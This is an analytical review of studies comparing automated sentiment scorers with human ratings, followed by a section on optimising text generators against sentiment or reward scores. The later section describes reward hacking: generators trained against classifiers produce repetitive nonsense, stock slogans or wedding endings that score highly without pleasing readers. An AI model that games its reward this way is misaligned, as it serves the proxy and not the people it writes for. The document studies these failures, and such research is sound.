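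The annotators agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for sentiment. If that figure were the reliability of one rating, the average of two would have a reliability of 0.64 and the ceiling for any scorer would be 0.80, which would put BERT close to that limit. This probably overstates how well BERT did, because kappa treats a disagreement between "positive" and "neither" as seriously as one between "positive" and "negative". The 0.47 also comes from labels that included the mixed category, and the annotators probably agreed more on the sentences left after the mixed ones were removed, which would raise the ceiling.

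Dropping the mixed sentences also removed texts that are hard for a scorer. A team working with stories could not do the same, because most stories contain both good and bad events, so few would be left.

In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) checked VADER on a much larger sample and got a lower correlation. They had several language models, including GPT-2, continue the openings of Wikipedia sentences about American film actors. They then sampled 1,960 texts, some of them original Wikipedia sentences, and hid the actors' names. At least three crowdworkers labelled each text positive, neutral or negative, and only majority labels counted. The researchers treated VADER scores of 0.5 or more as positive, −0.5 or less as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

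VADER's labels matched the majority on 80.6% of texts, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.52. The rates that Dhamala and colleagues report for each label explain the difference. If all 1,960 texts had a majority label, those rates imply roughly these counts:

| Label | From people | From VADER | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 380 | 335 | 215 |
| Neutral | 1,480 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Negative | 100 | 115 | 55 |

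Labelling every text neutral would be correct about 76% of the time, and VADER is only five percentage points more accurate. The counts give a kappa of about 0.49, which fits the modest correlation much better than the accuracy does. VADER missed almost half of the texts that people found positive or negative, and more than half of its negative labels were wrong.

VADER's errors nearly cancel out, so its total is still close to the human one. It labelled 17% of the texts positive, compared with 19% for people. It could therefore be used to estimate the overall share of positive texts in this collection, but not to pick out which texts are positive.

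Comparing two groups is riskier, because the scorer may make different errors on each. VADER labelled 6.9% of the texts about male actors negative and 4.7% of those about female actors, and Dhamala and colleagues read this as a bias against men. But the counts above imply that VADER wrongly labelled about 3% of all texts negative. If those mistakes fell mostly on texts about men, they could account for the whole gap. The published agreement figures combine the two groups, so they cannot rule this out.

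Several differences in method help explain why Dhamala and colleagues found 0.52 where Huang and colleagues found 0.67 to 0.79. Huang and colleagues correlated the scores themselves with an average of two labels. Dhamala and colleagues first converted VADER's scores into three labels, which discards the order of the texts within each label. About three quarters of their texts were neutral, which left few clearly positive or negative texts for VADER to separate. They also kept texts with mixed feelings as long as most of the crowdworkers chose the same label.

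The same study found a closer match with human labels for gender, which can be judged from individual words. Dhamala and colleagues counted 18 words such as "he" and "girls" to tell whether a text was about a man or a woman, and this count had a correlation of 0.88 with people's labels. The researchers suggest that sentiment scores match human ratings less closely because sentiment depends more on context.

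### A trained model that people re-scored

Huang and colleagues also had people label text from before and after training with an automated sentiment signal. They wanted a language model to write equally positive text whatever occupation or country the prompt named. They used Google's service to label text, trained a small classifier on those labels, and penalised the model whenever changing the occupation changed what the classifier detected.

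To measure the remaining gap, they compared the scores of continuations from two prompts, A and B:

gap = average over cut-offs t from 0 to 1 of | share of A's scores above t − share of B's scores above t |

The gap is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 1 if one prompt always gets a score of 0 and the other always gets 1. It is never smaller than the difference between the two average scores.

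People labelled 50 continuations of "You are an accountant, and you" and 50 of "You are a designer, and you" from each model. The gap between their labels for the two occupations fell from 0.333 in the base model to 0.056 in the tuned model. The gap between "Libya is" and "Iceland is" fell by about half, from 0.291 to 0.155. Two samples of 50 from the same prompt would typically differ by something like 0.05 to 0.07, so the labels show no detectable gap between the occupations after training.

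This evidence is encouraging, because training on an automated signal produced a change that people could confirm. It is also narrow, because Huang and colleagues' automated tests used 29 occupations and 10 countries, which make 406 and 45 possible pairs, and people checked only one pair of each. The gap also has no direction, so it does not show whether the text about accountants became happier or the text about designers became gloomier. The result therefore cannot show that training to raise a sentiment score raises human ratings of positivity.

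The tuned model also wrote less about the occupations it was given. The share of continuations rated relevant to the prompt by an automatic measure fell from 17.9% for the base model to 10.8% for the tuned model. The share that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 4.5%. Some of the gap may have closed because the tuned model's output depended less on whether the prompt said "accountant" or "designer". Sentiment labels alone would not reveal this loss of relevance.

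### Ranking systems that rewrite reviews

Before chatbots, many researchers built systems to turn a negative review sentence into a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping its subject. Li and colleagues compared seven such systems, four of which were their own. For each set of reviews, they trained a classifier on the same data as the systems and counted how often it labelled a rewritten sentence with the requested sentiment. Crowdworkers read 400 rewritten sentences from each system and gave each sentence two marks out of 5, one for how well it matched the requested sentiment and one for how much of the original content it kept.

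| System | Yelp: marks | Yelp: classifier | Amazon: marks | Amazon: classifier | Amazon: content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleEmbedding | 2.1 | 9% | 2.8 | 43% | 2.9 |
| MultiDecoder | 3.0 | 48% | 2.8 | 68% | 2.6 |
| CrossAligned | 3.5 | 74% | 2.9 | 74% | 2.5 |
| TemplateBased | 3.9 | 82% | 3.1 | 69% | 3.6 |
| DeleteOnly | 3.9 | 86% | 3.2 | 46% | 3.8 |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | 4.0 | 89% | 3.4 | 48% | 3.7 |
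| RetrieveOnly | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 | 70% | 2.8 |

On Yelp's reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the classifier and the raters ranked the systems almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. On Amazon's product reviews, the correlation was −0.04. The raters scored DeleteAndRetrieve highest on Amazon, but the classifier detected the requested sentiment in only 48% of its sentences. CrossAligned had the highest classifier score, though the raters placed it near the bottom.

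The raters' marks cover a much narrower range on Amazon (2.8 to 3.4) than on Yelp (2.1 to 4.2), which makes the systems harder to rank correctly. If single marks have a standard deviation of about 1.3, each average is accurate to within about 0.13, so a difference of 0.1 between two systems may be noise. But the raters put DeleteAndRetrieve half a mark above CrossAligned, a gap too large for noise of that size, while the classifier scored it 26 percentage points lower. With only seven systems, the true correlation on Amazon could lie almost anywhere from −0.8 to 0.7, but it is very unlikely to be as high as on Yelp.

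Li and colleagues looked through the Amazon output for an explanation. They found that people mostly praise some kinds of product and mostly complain about others. A classifier trained on such reviews can learn to treat the product itself as evidence of sentiment. Its predictions became unreliable when the rewriting systems had to produce complaints about well-liked products or praise for unpopular ones.

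One of their examples shows how this could penalise a good system. The task was to make the sentence "i would definitely recommend this for a cute case" negative. DeleteAndRetrieve produced "i would not recommend this for a cute case". If nearly all the reviews of cases in the training data were positive, the word "case" would make the classifier more likely to label this sentence positive, which is wrong. CrossAligned produced "i would not recommend this for a long time", which makes less sense but no longer contains "case".

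The table fits this account. DeleteOnly and DeleteAndRetrieve kept the most content on Amazon and got some of the lowest classifier scores, while CrossAligned kept the least and got the highest. The Spearman correlation between content kept and classifier score is about −0.64 across the seven systems. TemplateBased is an exception, and with so few systems, a correlation of this size could occur by chance. Li and colleagues did not count how many of the classifier's errors involved product words, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

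Li and colleagues also tested the seven systems on image captions rewritten to be romantic or humorous, where the correlation was 0.98. Across all three datasets it was 0.81 (p < 0.01), and a reader who saw only that figure would have had no reason to distrust the Amazon scores. The Yelp and Amazon classifiers were each trained on the same kind of short consumer review that they scored. Applying a review classifier to stories would take it much further from its training data.

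### Agreement on single rewrites

The near-perfect ranking on Yelp was possible without close agreement on single sentences. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) studied Yelp sentences rewritten by three systems, including CrossAligned and DeleteAndRetrieve. Three crowdworkers compared 244 rewritten sentences from each system with the originals and rated the difference in sentiment from 1 (identical) to 5 (completely different). Half of the sentences had been rewritten from negative to positive and half from positive to negative.

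Mir and colleagues tried two small classifiers. When the classifiers scored only the rewritten sentence, their Pearson correlations with the average human rating were 0.52 and 0.54, averaged over the three systems. These correlations are moderate, whereas Li and colleagues found 0.99 on the same kind of text and with two of the same systems. The two results are compatible because the systems' classifier scores on Yelp varied so widely, from 9% to 95%.

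Mir and colleagues also scored each rewrite's change from the original. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of label probabilities into another. With two labels, if the classifier gives the original sentence a 0.40 probability of being positive and the rewrite 0.90, the distance is 0.50. A rewrite that goes from 0.85 to 0.90 gets only 0.05, although both rewrites end at 0.90. They counted changes in the wrong direction as negative.

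Scoring the change in sentiment raised the average correlations slightly, to 0.54 and 0.56. Nearly all the gain came from DeleteAndRetrieve, where the better classifier's correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.57. For the other two systems, it rose by less than 0.01. This method makes sense if the raters also judged the change, but most of the disagreement between the scores and the ratings remained.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, compared newer language models with the human ratings from Mir and colleagues. They prompted the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to rate how strongly each rewrite had changed in the requested direction. Its ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, lower than the figures for the small classifiers from 2019. The comparison is loose because Mir and colleagues averaged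 the correlations for separate systems.

Pauli and colleagues did better with smaller Llama models by reading the models' word probabilities and not asking for a rating. They calculated how likely each word of the rewritten sentence was under three instructions: make the original more positive, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is:

strength = average over words of [ p(word, told to make it positive) − the larger of p(word, told to paraphrase) and p(word, told to repeat) ]

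A word adds to the score if asking for positivity makes that word more likely. For example, if "The president has lunch" becomes "The president enjoys lunch", "enjoys" should add to the score and the other words should add little. This method reached 0.54 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.57 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Asking for a rating did worse on sentiment but better in two other comparisons. On formality, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.57, while the word-probability method with the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0.19. On a new test set covering six kinds of rewriting, the figures were 0.63 and 0.48. The weaker result on sentiment may be partly due to the ties that whole-number ratings produce.

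Scorers ranging from small classifiers to a large language model all reached between 0.46 and 0.57 on these ratings. Noise in the human ratings may be lowering all of these scores, but it is impossible to say by how much without knowing how reliable the averaged ratings are. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Pauli and colleagues show how much a metric's agreement with human ratings can depend on the test texts, though their example concerns whether a rewrite kept the original content, not how positive it was. BLEU, which counts words and phrases that two sentences share, had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings of content on the Yelp rewrites. They then wrote 50 sentiment rewrites of their own, some that changed much of the wording but kept the content, and others that stayed close to the original wording but introduced a factual error. On these, the correlation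 was −0.82. BLEU had tracked content on the Yelp rewrites only because those that kept more of the wording usually kept more of the content. A sentiment scorer that counts cheerful words could likewise pass an ordinary test but fail when a generator puts cheerful words in a sad story.

### A novel, sentence by sentence

Bizzoni and Feldkamp's study of *The Old Man and the Sea* covers fiction, though a person wrote every sentence of it. The two readers read the novel in order and rated how positive the feeling expressed in each sentence was, trying not to let the surrounding story influence them. The automated scorers received each sentence on its own. These are the Pearson correlations with the readers' average:

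| Scorer | Made for or trained on | All 1,923 sentences | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Tweets | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa, multilingual | Tweets | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Syuzhet (word list) | Novels | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| VADER (word list) | Social media posts | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Product reviews | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The two classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had learned from tweets. Both clearly beat the two that had learned from reviews, and those two also did worse than the word lists. This supports the worry that a review classifier partly learns to detect verdicts. But the classifiers also differ in their networks and labels, so the training text may not explain the whole gap. DistilBERT, for example, has no neutral label, even though almost two thirds of the sentences had an average reader rating between 5 and 6 on the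 ten-point scale.

DistilBERT's lack of a neutral label hardly affects its correlation with the readers' ratings, but it puts the scores themselves much further from those ratings. On a scale from −1 to 1, DistilBERT's scores differed from the readers' by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.23 for VADER. The two tools' correlations are nearly the same, so a team choosing between them by correlation would see little reason to prefer either.

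The two readers' ratings correlated at 0.65. Standard reliability formulas give their average a reliability of about 0.79, which limits a scorer's correlation with that average to about 0.89. RoBERTa's correlation of 0.63 with the average therefore corresponds to about 0.71 with the average of unlimited readers. RoBERTa correlated with the individual readers at 0.59 and 0.56, only a little below the readers' correlation with each other. That is a good result for a classifier trained on tweets, though two readers with similar literary training may agree more than ordinary readers would.

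Averaging several scorers helped. The mean of all six had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings, and the mean of the two RoBERTa classifiers and Syuzhet reached 0.70. Bizzoni and Feldkamp chose those three because they had done best on the same novel, so their correlation would probably be somewhat lower on a new text.

Smoothing both the scores and the ratings raised every correlation, including the one between the readers, which went from 0.65 to 0.92. It also put Syuzhet ahead of both RoBERTa classifiers. Bizzoni and Feldkamp suggest that Syuzhet's mistakes on single sentences are large but rare enough for smoothing to cancel them.

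The smoothed figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve are nearly the same, so the curve contains far fewer than 1,923 independent observations, and two curves that share a few slow rises and falls will correlate strongly. A story of twenty sentences leaves little to smooth, so the sentence-level figures are a better guide to how closely scores will match human ratings of short passages. The smoothed figures apply to the broad course of a long book.

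The readers judged the sentences of a single novel rather than its plot, so neither set of figures shows whether a scorer can identify the happier of two novels. The scorers may also do worse on Hemingway's understated prose than they would on other fiction.

### What carries over to whole generated stories

None of these studies had people rate whole generated stories for positivity. The generated texts are single sentences, mostly from models that predate current chatbots, and the fiction comes from a novel. Recent work has not collected such ratings either. In 2026, Ye and colleagues found good agreement between a classifier and two raters, but on messages that students had written.

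It is risky for a story team to borrow one of these correlations as a rough estimate, because a correlation falls when the texts vary less in positivity. Suppose the team's scorer makes errors of the same size as BERT's did for Huang and colleagues, but the generator's stories vary only half as much in human-rated positivity as those 100 sentences did. By the formula for the effect of a narrow range, the correlation would fall from 0.79 to 0.54. With the same halving of variation, RoBERTa's correlation of 0.63 on the novel would fall to 0.38.

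There is some reason to expect a narrow range, since studies by Ha and O'Donoghue and by Wang and colleagues both found signs that generated text leans positive. But those findings come from sentiment tools rather than readers, so they cannot establish how positive generated stories are.

Errors could also be larger or smaller for whole stories than for single sentences. A story score could be more accurate than its sentence scores if the mistakes cancel out, as they seem to have done for Syuzhet, but repeated mistakes will not. Ratings of separate sentences also don't show whether a scorer handles the order of events correctly.

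The table collects the main results. The human ratings concern single texts except where it says that they concern rankings or a smoothed curve.

| Text type | Scorer | Raters | Sample | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences (Huang and colleagues) | BERT; Google's service; word list | 2 per sentence | 100 sentences, minus mixed ones | Spearman | 0.79; 0.75; 0.67 |
| Generated and Wikipedia sentences (Dhamala and colleagues) | VADER, cut into three labels | At least 3 per text, majority label | 1,960 texts | Spearman; accuracy | 0.52; 81% |
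| Rewritten Yelp reviews, ranking of systems (Li and colleagues) | Classifier trained on Yelp | Crowdworkers | 7 systems, 400 sentences each | Spearman | 0.99 |
| Rewritten Amazon reviews, ranking of systems (Li and colleagues) | Classifier trained on Amazon | Crowdworkers | 7 systems, 400 sentences each | Spearman | −0.04 |
| Rewritten Yelp reviews (Mir and colleagues) | Two small classifiers | 3 per sentence | 244 sentences from each of 3 systems | Pearson, averaged over systems | 0.52 to 0.56 |
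| Rewritten Yelp reviews (Pauli and colleagues) | Prompted Llama 3; word probabilities | Ratings from Mir and colleagues | Sentences from Mir and colleagues | Pearson | 0.46; 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Sentences of a human-written novel (Bizzoni and Feldkamp) | Four classifiers, two word lists | 2 per sentence | 1,923 sentences | Pearson | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| The same novel as a smoothed curve (Bizzoni and Feldkamp) | The same six | The same 2 | One novel | Pearson | 0.68 to 0.96 |

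## What happens when a generator is optimised against a sentiment score

Nearly all the published correlations come from texts that were not selected for high scores or produced by a generator trained to achieve them. Selecting for high scores favours texts that the scorer overrates, even when its errors are purely random.

### How selection picks up errors

Write the score of a story as:

score = human positivity + error

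Suppose the two terms are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and its correlation with human positivity is 1/√2, about 0.71. That would be a good result by the standards of the studies above.

Suppose we draw 16 continuations of one opening and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the score rises by about 2.5. A story can score highest because readers would find it happy or because the scorer overrates it. Human positivity and scorer error vary equally in this example, so each accounts for half of the rise, and human positivity increases by only about 1.25.

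Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for normal errors:

expected positivity = mean positivity + (score − mean score) × V(positivity) / [V(positivity) + V(error)]

The fraction at the end is the square of the correlation between score and human positivity. A modest correlation is therefore worse than it looks:

| Correlation | Share of the score's rise that is real | Rise in human positivity from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
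|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81% | 1.6 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 0.5 |

The correlation among continuations of the same opening is the one that matters. The last row uses the figure Landesberg found for chatbot answers to the same prompt.

Scoring the chosen stories again does not reveal that their scores are inflated, because the classifier repeats the same error on the same text. Training the generator on the score can do more damage than best-of-n selection, because it also makes the writing patterns that cause these errors more common.

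Even so, under these assumptions more selection never lowers human positivity. Best-of-1,000 raises the score by 4.6 and human positivity by 2.3. A team that knew the correlation could scale down its reported gain to match. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error cannot explain a target that rises and then falls.

### When very large errors are not rare enough

The errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In an invented example, everything is as before except that one story in a thousand contains a quirk that adds an enormous bonus to its score. The bonuses vary so widely that the story with the largest one always scores highest, but readers find stories with the quirk no happier than average.

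| Stories drawn | Chance that at least one has the quirk | Rise in human positivity | Rise without the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The sentiment score is higher at n = 10,000 than at any smaller n, but the latest increase brings no benefit to readers. A validation study of 200 base-model stories would have an 82% chance of missing the quirk entirely, so the correlation between the score and human judgements would probably look fine.

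Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a limiting version of this, in which only texts scoring above a cut-off are kept and the cut-off keeps rising. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept texts falls back to the base model's average. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average quality keeps rising, provided quality has no upper limit.

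They also prove that a limit on KL divergence does not prevent the bad case. Suppose the base model writes a particular text once in a million attempts, and that text scores 1,000 points above average. A tuned model that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average score by 10 points, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.08 nats.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails by having Starling 7B, an open reward model for chatbot answers, score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A tuned model that wrote the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would use up more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. That is reassuring for this reward model, but the search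 covered a tiny part of the possible texts and did not involve sentiment.

A sentiment score that stays between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as one way to prevent the catastrophe. But a bound only limits how much a single text can add to the average, so the generator can still write a slightly overrated text every time. The theory's encouraging result also requires errors to be independent of the target, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this. A scorer that counts cheerful words certainly would, because its largest errors fall on unhappy stories full of cheerful words.

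### Text that the scorer has never met

Training also leads the generator to produce kinds of text on which nobody has tested the scorer. Gao and colleagues describe this as a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their example, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

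In ordinary reviews, a text with three uses of "love" is probably more favourable than a text with one, and a classifier may score a text with thirty higher still. Such texts are rare in both the classifier's training reviews and the base model's stories, so an ordinary validation sample doesn't show how the classifier scores them. A generator will produce many of them if each extra "love" raises its reward.

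A related error occurs when a scorer rewards features that go with happiness but do not cause it. Writers put weddings into happy stories, so a scorer can learn that weddings indicate happiness. Adding a wedding to a story about a bankruptcy then raises the score without making the story happier. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this type to behave much like random noise, and they attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to text unlike the scorer's training data.

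### What the KL penalty allows

The usual defence is to penalise the generator for moving away from the base model. Ziegler and colleagues give the exact solution to the penalised objective for any opening:

tuned probability of a text ∝ base probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The formula keeps the base model's relative probabilities for texts with equal scores and multiplies the odds in favour of texts with higher scores. The smaller β is, the larger the multiplier.

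The choice of scale therefore matters. A classifier that gives two texts logits of 4 and 8 assigns both a probability above 0.98 of being positive. If the reward is the logit and β is 1, the first text's base probability is multiplied by 55 and the second's by nearly 3,000. If the reward is the probability instead, the two factors are almost identical. Using logits rewards the generator for raising the classifier's confidence even further, a change that readers may not notice.

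In this invented example, the base model can continue an opening in three ways. The scores are logits, and readers give marks out of 7.

| | Ordinary story | Warm story | Stock phrase | KL (nats) | Average score | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 8 | | | |
| Readers' mark | 4 | 6 | 2 | | | |
| Base model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| β = 2 | 76% | 23% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
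| β = 1 | 46% | 38% | 15% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99% | 9.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

A strong penalty gives readers a small but real improvement. Halving β from 2 to 1 quadruples the average score but leaves readers' average judgement unchanged, because the extra warm stories and the extra stock phrases cancel out. When β is halved again, almost every output is the stock phrase. The scorer is the same throughout, and it ranks the warm story above the ordinary one, as readers do. Its one serious error is on the stock phrase, which a sample of 200 base-model stories would have only a 2% chance of including.

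### Book excerpts, Amazon reviews and 5,000 human choices

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI compared two sources of reward for training a text generator: a sentiment classifier and a reward model trained on human choices. They started with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on books, which was given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and generated 24 more. They trained one version of the generator against each reward, then asked people which version's continuations they preferred.

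The classifier was a small network trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and its logit served as the reward. For the second version, labellers saw an excerpt with four continuations from the base model and chose the most "positive and happy" one. They were told to consider the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood implied by events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. Ziegler and colleagues fitted a reward model to 5,000 such choices and trained the generator against it, adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence at about 10 nats.

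They then compared the generators on 1,024 excerpts from a test set, with three labellers per comparison and the majority deciding:

| Comparison | Preferred the generator trained on 5,000 choices |
|---|---|
| Against the base model | 88% |
| Against the generator trained on the Amazon classifier | 77% |
| Against a generator trained on 20,000 choices | 48% |
| Against a generator with fresh choices collected during training | 50% |

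So 5,000 choices were enough on this task, and asking people about the tuned model's own text during training brought no further gain. The labels were noisy, since two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. The paper's appendix gives 44% for agreement between a researcher and a labeller, while its main text gives 38%. Random mistakes by labellers pull a comparison towards 50%, so they would make the gap between the generators look smaller than it is.

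Ziegler and colleagues used the same company's labellers for training and evaluation, which they call "perilous". Such an evaluation can show that the generator learned to please those labellers, but not that the labellers' choices capture what the researchers wanted. Their summarisation experiments show how this can go wrong. Labellers preferred a tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, although the model mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

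The sentiment samples may show something similar. The paper prints nine continuations from each generator for the same three excerpts. Someone smiles, or has a great smile, in seven of the nine from the generator trained on human choices, compared with two from the classifier-trained generator and none from the base model. Nine samples are few, and smiles are a good sign of happiness, so this doesn't make the labellers wrong. But the reward model built from human choices was also a proxy, and the generator may have found a shortcut to a high reward.

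The classifier-trained generator's text reads more like something a satisfied customer would write. In a tense scene with a character named Gunnar, someone says, "I love this whole room." Elsewhere the text praises "a great story" and calls a man "a real hero" twice in a row. These samples are anecdotal, but they fit the suspicion that a review classifier rewards expressions of approval more than happy events.

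That explanation may not fully account for the 77%, because people chose between whole continuations and may have rejected some for clumsy writing, repetition or offensive content, even though the question was about happiness. The two rewards also differed in several ways. One was trained on Amazon reviews, using verdicts on products and no rule about offensive text, while the other was trained on book continuations, using answers to the same question that the evaluation asked. An automated score from a classifier trained on human labels for the mood of fiction might have done much better than the Amazon one.

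Training on the classifier may still have improved the generator, though much less than training on human choices did. Ziegler and colleagues report no direct comparison between the classifier-trained generator and the base model, but the result can be estimated roughly if preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. The generator trained on human choices beat the base model 88% of the time (odds of 7.3) and the classifier-trained generator 77% of the time (odds of 3.3). Dividing 7.3 by 3.3 gives the classifier-trained generator odds of about 2.2 against the base model, so it would win about 69% of the time. Huang and colleagues' training on automated labels also produced a change that human labels confirmed, so optimising against an imperfect scorer can work.

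The percentages are also less certain than 1,024 excerpts might suggest. Ziegler and colleagues left out error bars because they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variation.

### Nonsense, weddings and one sentence 4,418 times

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the classifier-trained generator stopped writing coherent English and produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" whatever the excerpt. The average logit was about 8.0, which means the classifier assigned this text a 99.97% probability of being positive. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, the generator wrote slightly more varied nonsense with the same score.

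A KL penalty keeps generated text fluent but does not correct a wrong reward. A programming error at OpenAI demonstrated this in a run that used human labels. The error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the generator towards the lowest reward while still keeping its text close to natural language. Because labellers had rated explicit content very low, the generator soon wrote only coherent but explicit text, even from innocent openings.

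There is also a well-known example that is second-hand and has never appeared in a paper. According to an online discussion, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a positive-sentiment reward model, and every story it wrote then ended up at a wedding party. The transition was usually sensible, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. One participant suggested that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment that probably predicted positive sentiment much more confidently for weddings than for other happy events, so a wedding would score highest however the story began.

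If the account is accurate, this failure is harder to detect than the nonsense because the loss is in variety, which neither a scorer nor a rater can judge from one story at a time. Each story might be readable and cheerful, and a rater who saw only one might reasonably give it a 6. Human ratings of positivity may even have risen, in which case the failure would not count as overoptimisation of that target. The suggested explanation is plausible, since a classifier's score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is positive rather than how happy the text is.

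Published samples show a similar loss of variety. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". With the classifier's label as the only reward, the generator produced phrases such as "highest quality performance performance performance", which the classifier labelled very positive.

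They also tried the penalised method from Ziegler and colleagues. In 10,000 samples, that generator wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times and another newspaper slogan 3,560 times, so two sentences made up about 80% of its output. The first is polite, though few readers would pick it as an example of very positive writing. A base model trained on web pages already writes stock text like this fairly often, so repeating it adds a smaller KL penalty than repeating something rare.

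The formula for the optimum shows that the penalty was only partly at fault. The reward was either 0 or 1, so all accepted texts received the same reward, and the ideal tuned model would have produced them in the same proportions as the base model. Two slogans surely do not make up 80% of the very positive text that GPT-2 would write without tuning, so the training algorithm must have stopped well short of the ideal. Khalifa and colleagues found it much less stable than their own method, which trains the generator directly towards the ideal distribution. Poor variety can therefore come from the algorithm as well as from the scorer.

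### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation date from 2022 and concern general instructions, not sentiment. Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised generators against the smaller models, and recorded how the gold score changed.

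The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here *a* reflects how much real improvement the proxy initially brings, and *b* reflects how quickly further optimisation undoes that improvement. Gao and colleagues connect *a* with the random errors described above and *b* mainly with unfamiliar text. Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*.

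Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. It falls back to the base model's level at d = 5, or 25 nats. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and falling back to the base model's level would take about 200 billion. With these invented numbers, a team using best-of-n might waste effort but could hardly end up worse off than with the base model. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit on how far it can move from the base model.

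Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold score.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty, one of the usual defences, did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Another defence is to divide training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. Their formula predicts that this raises the final gold score by b × d × log k if the coefficients stay the same from round to round. Retraining the reward model helps with unfamiliar text but not with random error. Ziegler and colleagues saw no benefit from fresh labels in their sentiment task, perhaps because 10 nats of divergence was too little for b to matter.

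The gold score is itself the output of a model, and Gao and colleagues state that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture. A larger gold model reproduces this difference in complexity but not a difference in kind, such as that between a verdict on a product and the mood of a story.

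Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that comes somewhat closer to testing against human judgement. They split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then optimised a generator against the first model and used the second only for checking. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The two models were trained on separate data, but the check would have missed any errors common to both halves.

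Recent work confirms the early part of the curve and adds a limit that depends on the data. Aouad and colleagues, writing in September 2026, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n with n as high as 8,192. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain over the base model can never exceed:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

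K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, quadrupling the divergence at most doubles the gain. Once the other term is smaller, only more comparisons can raise the limit on the gain.

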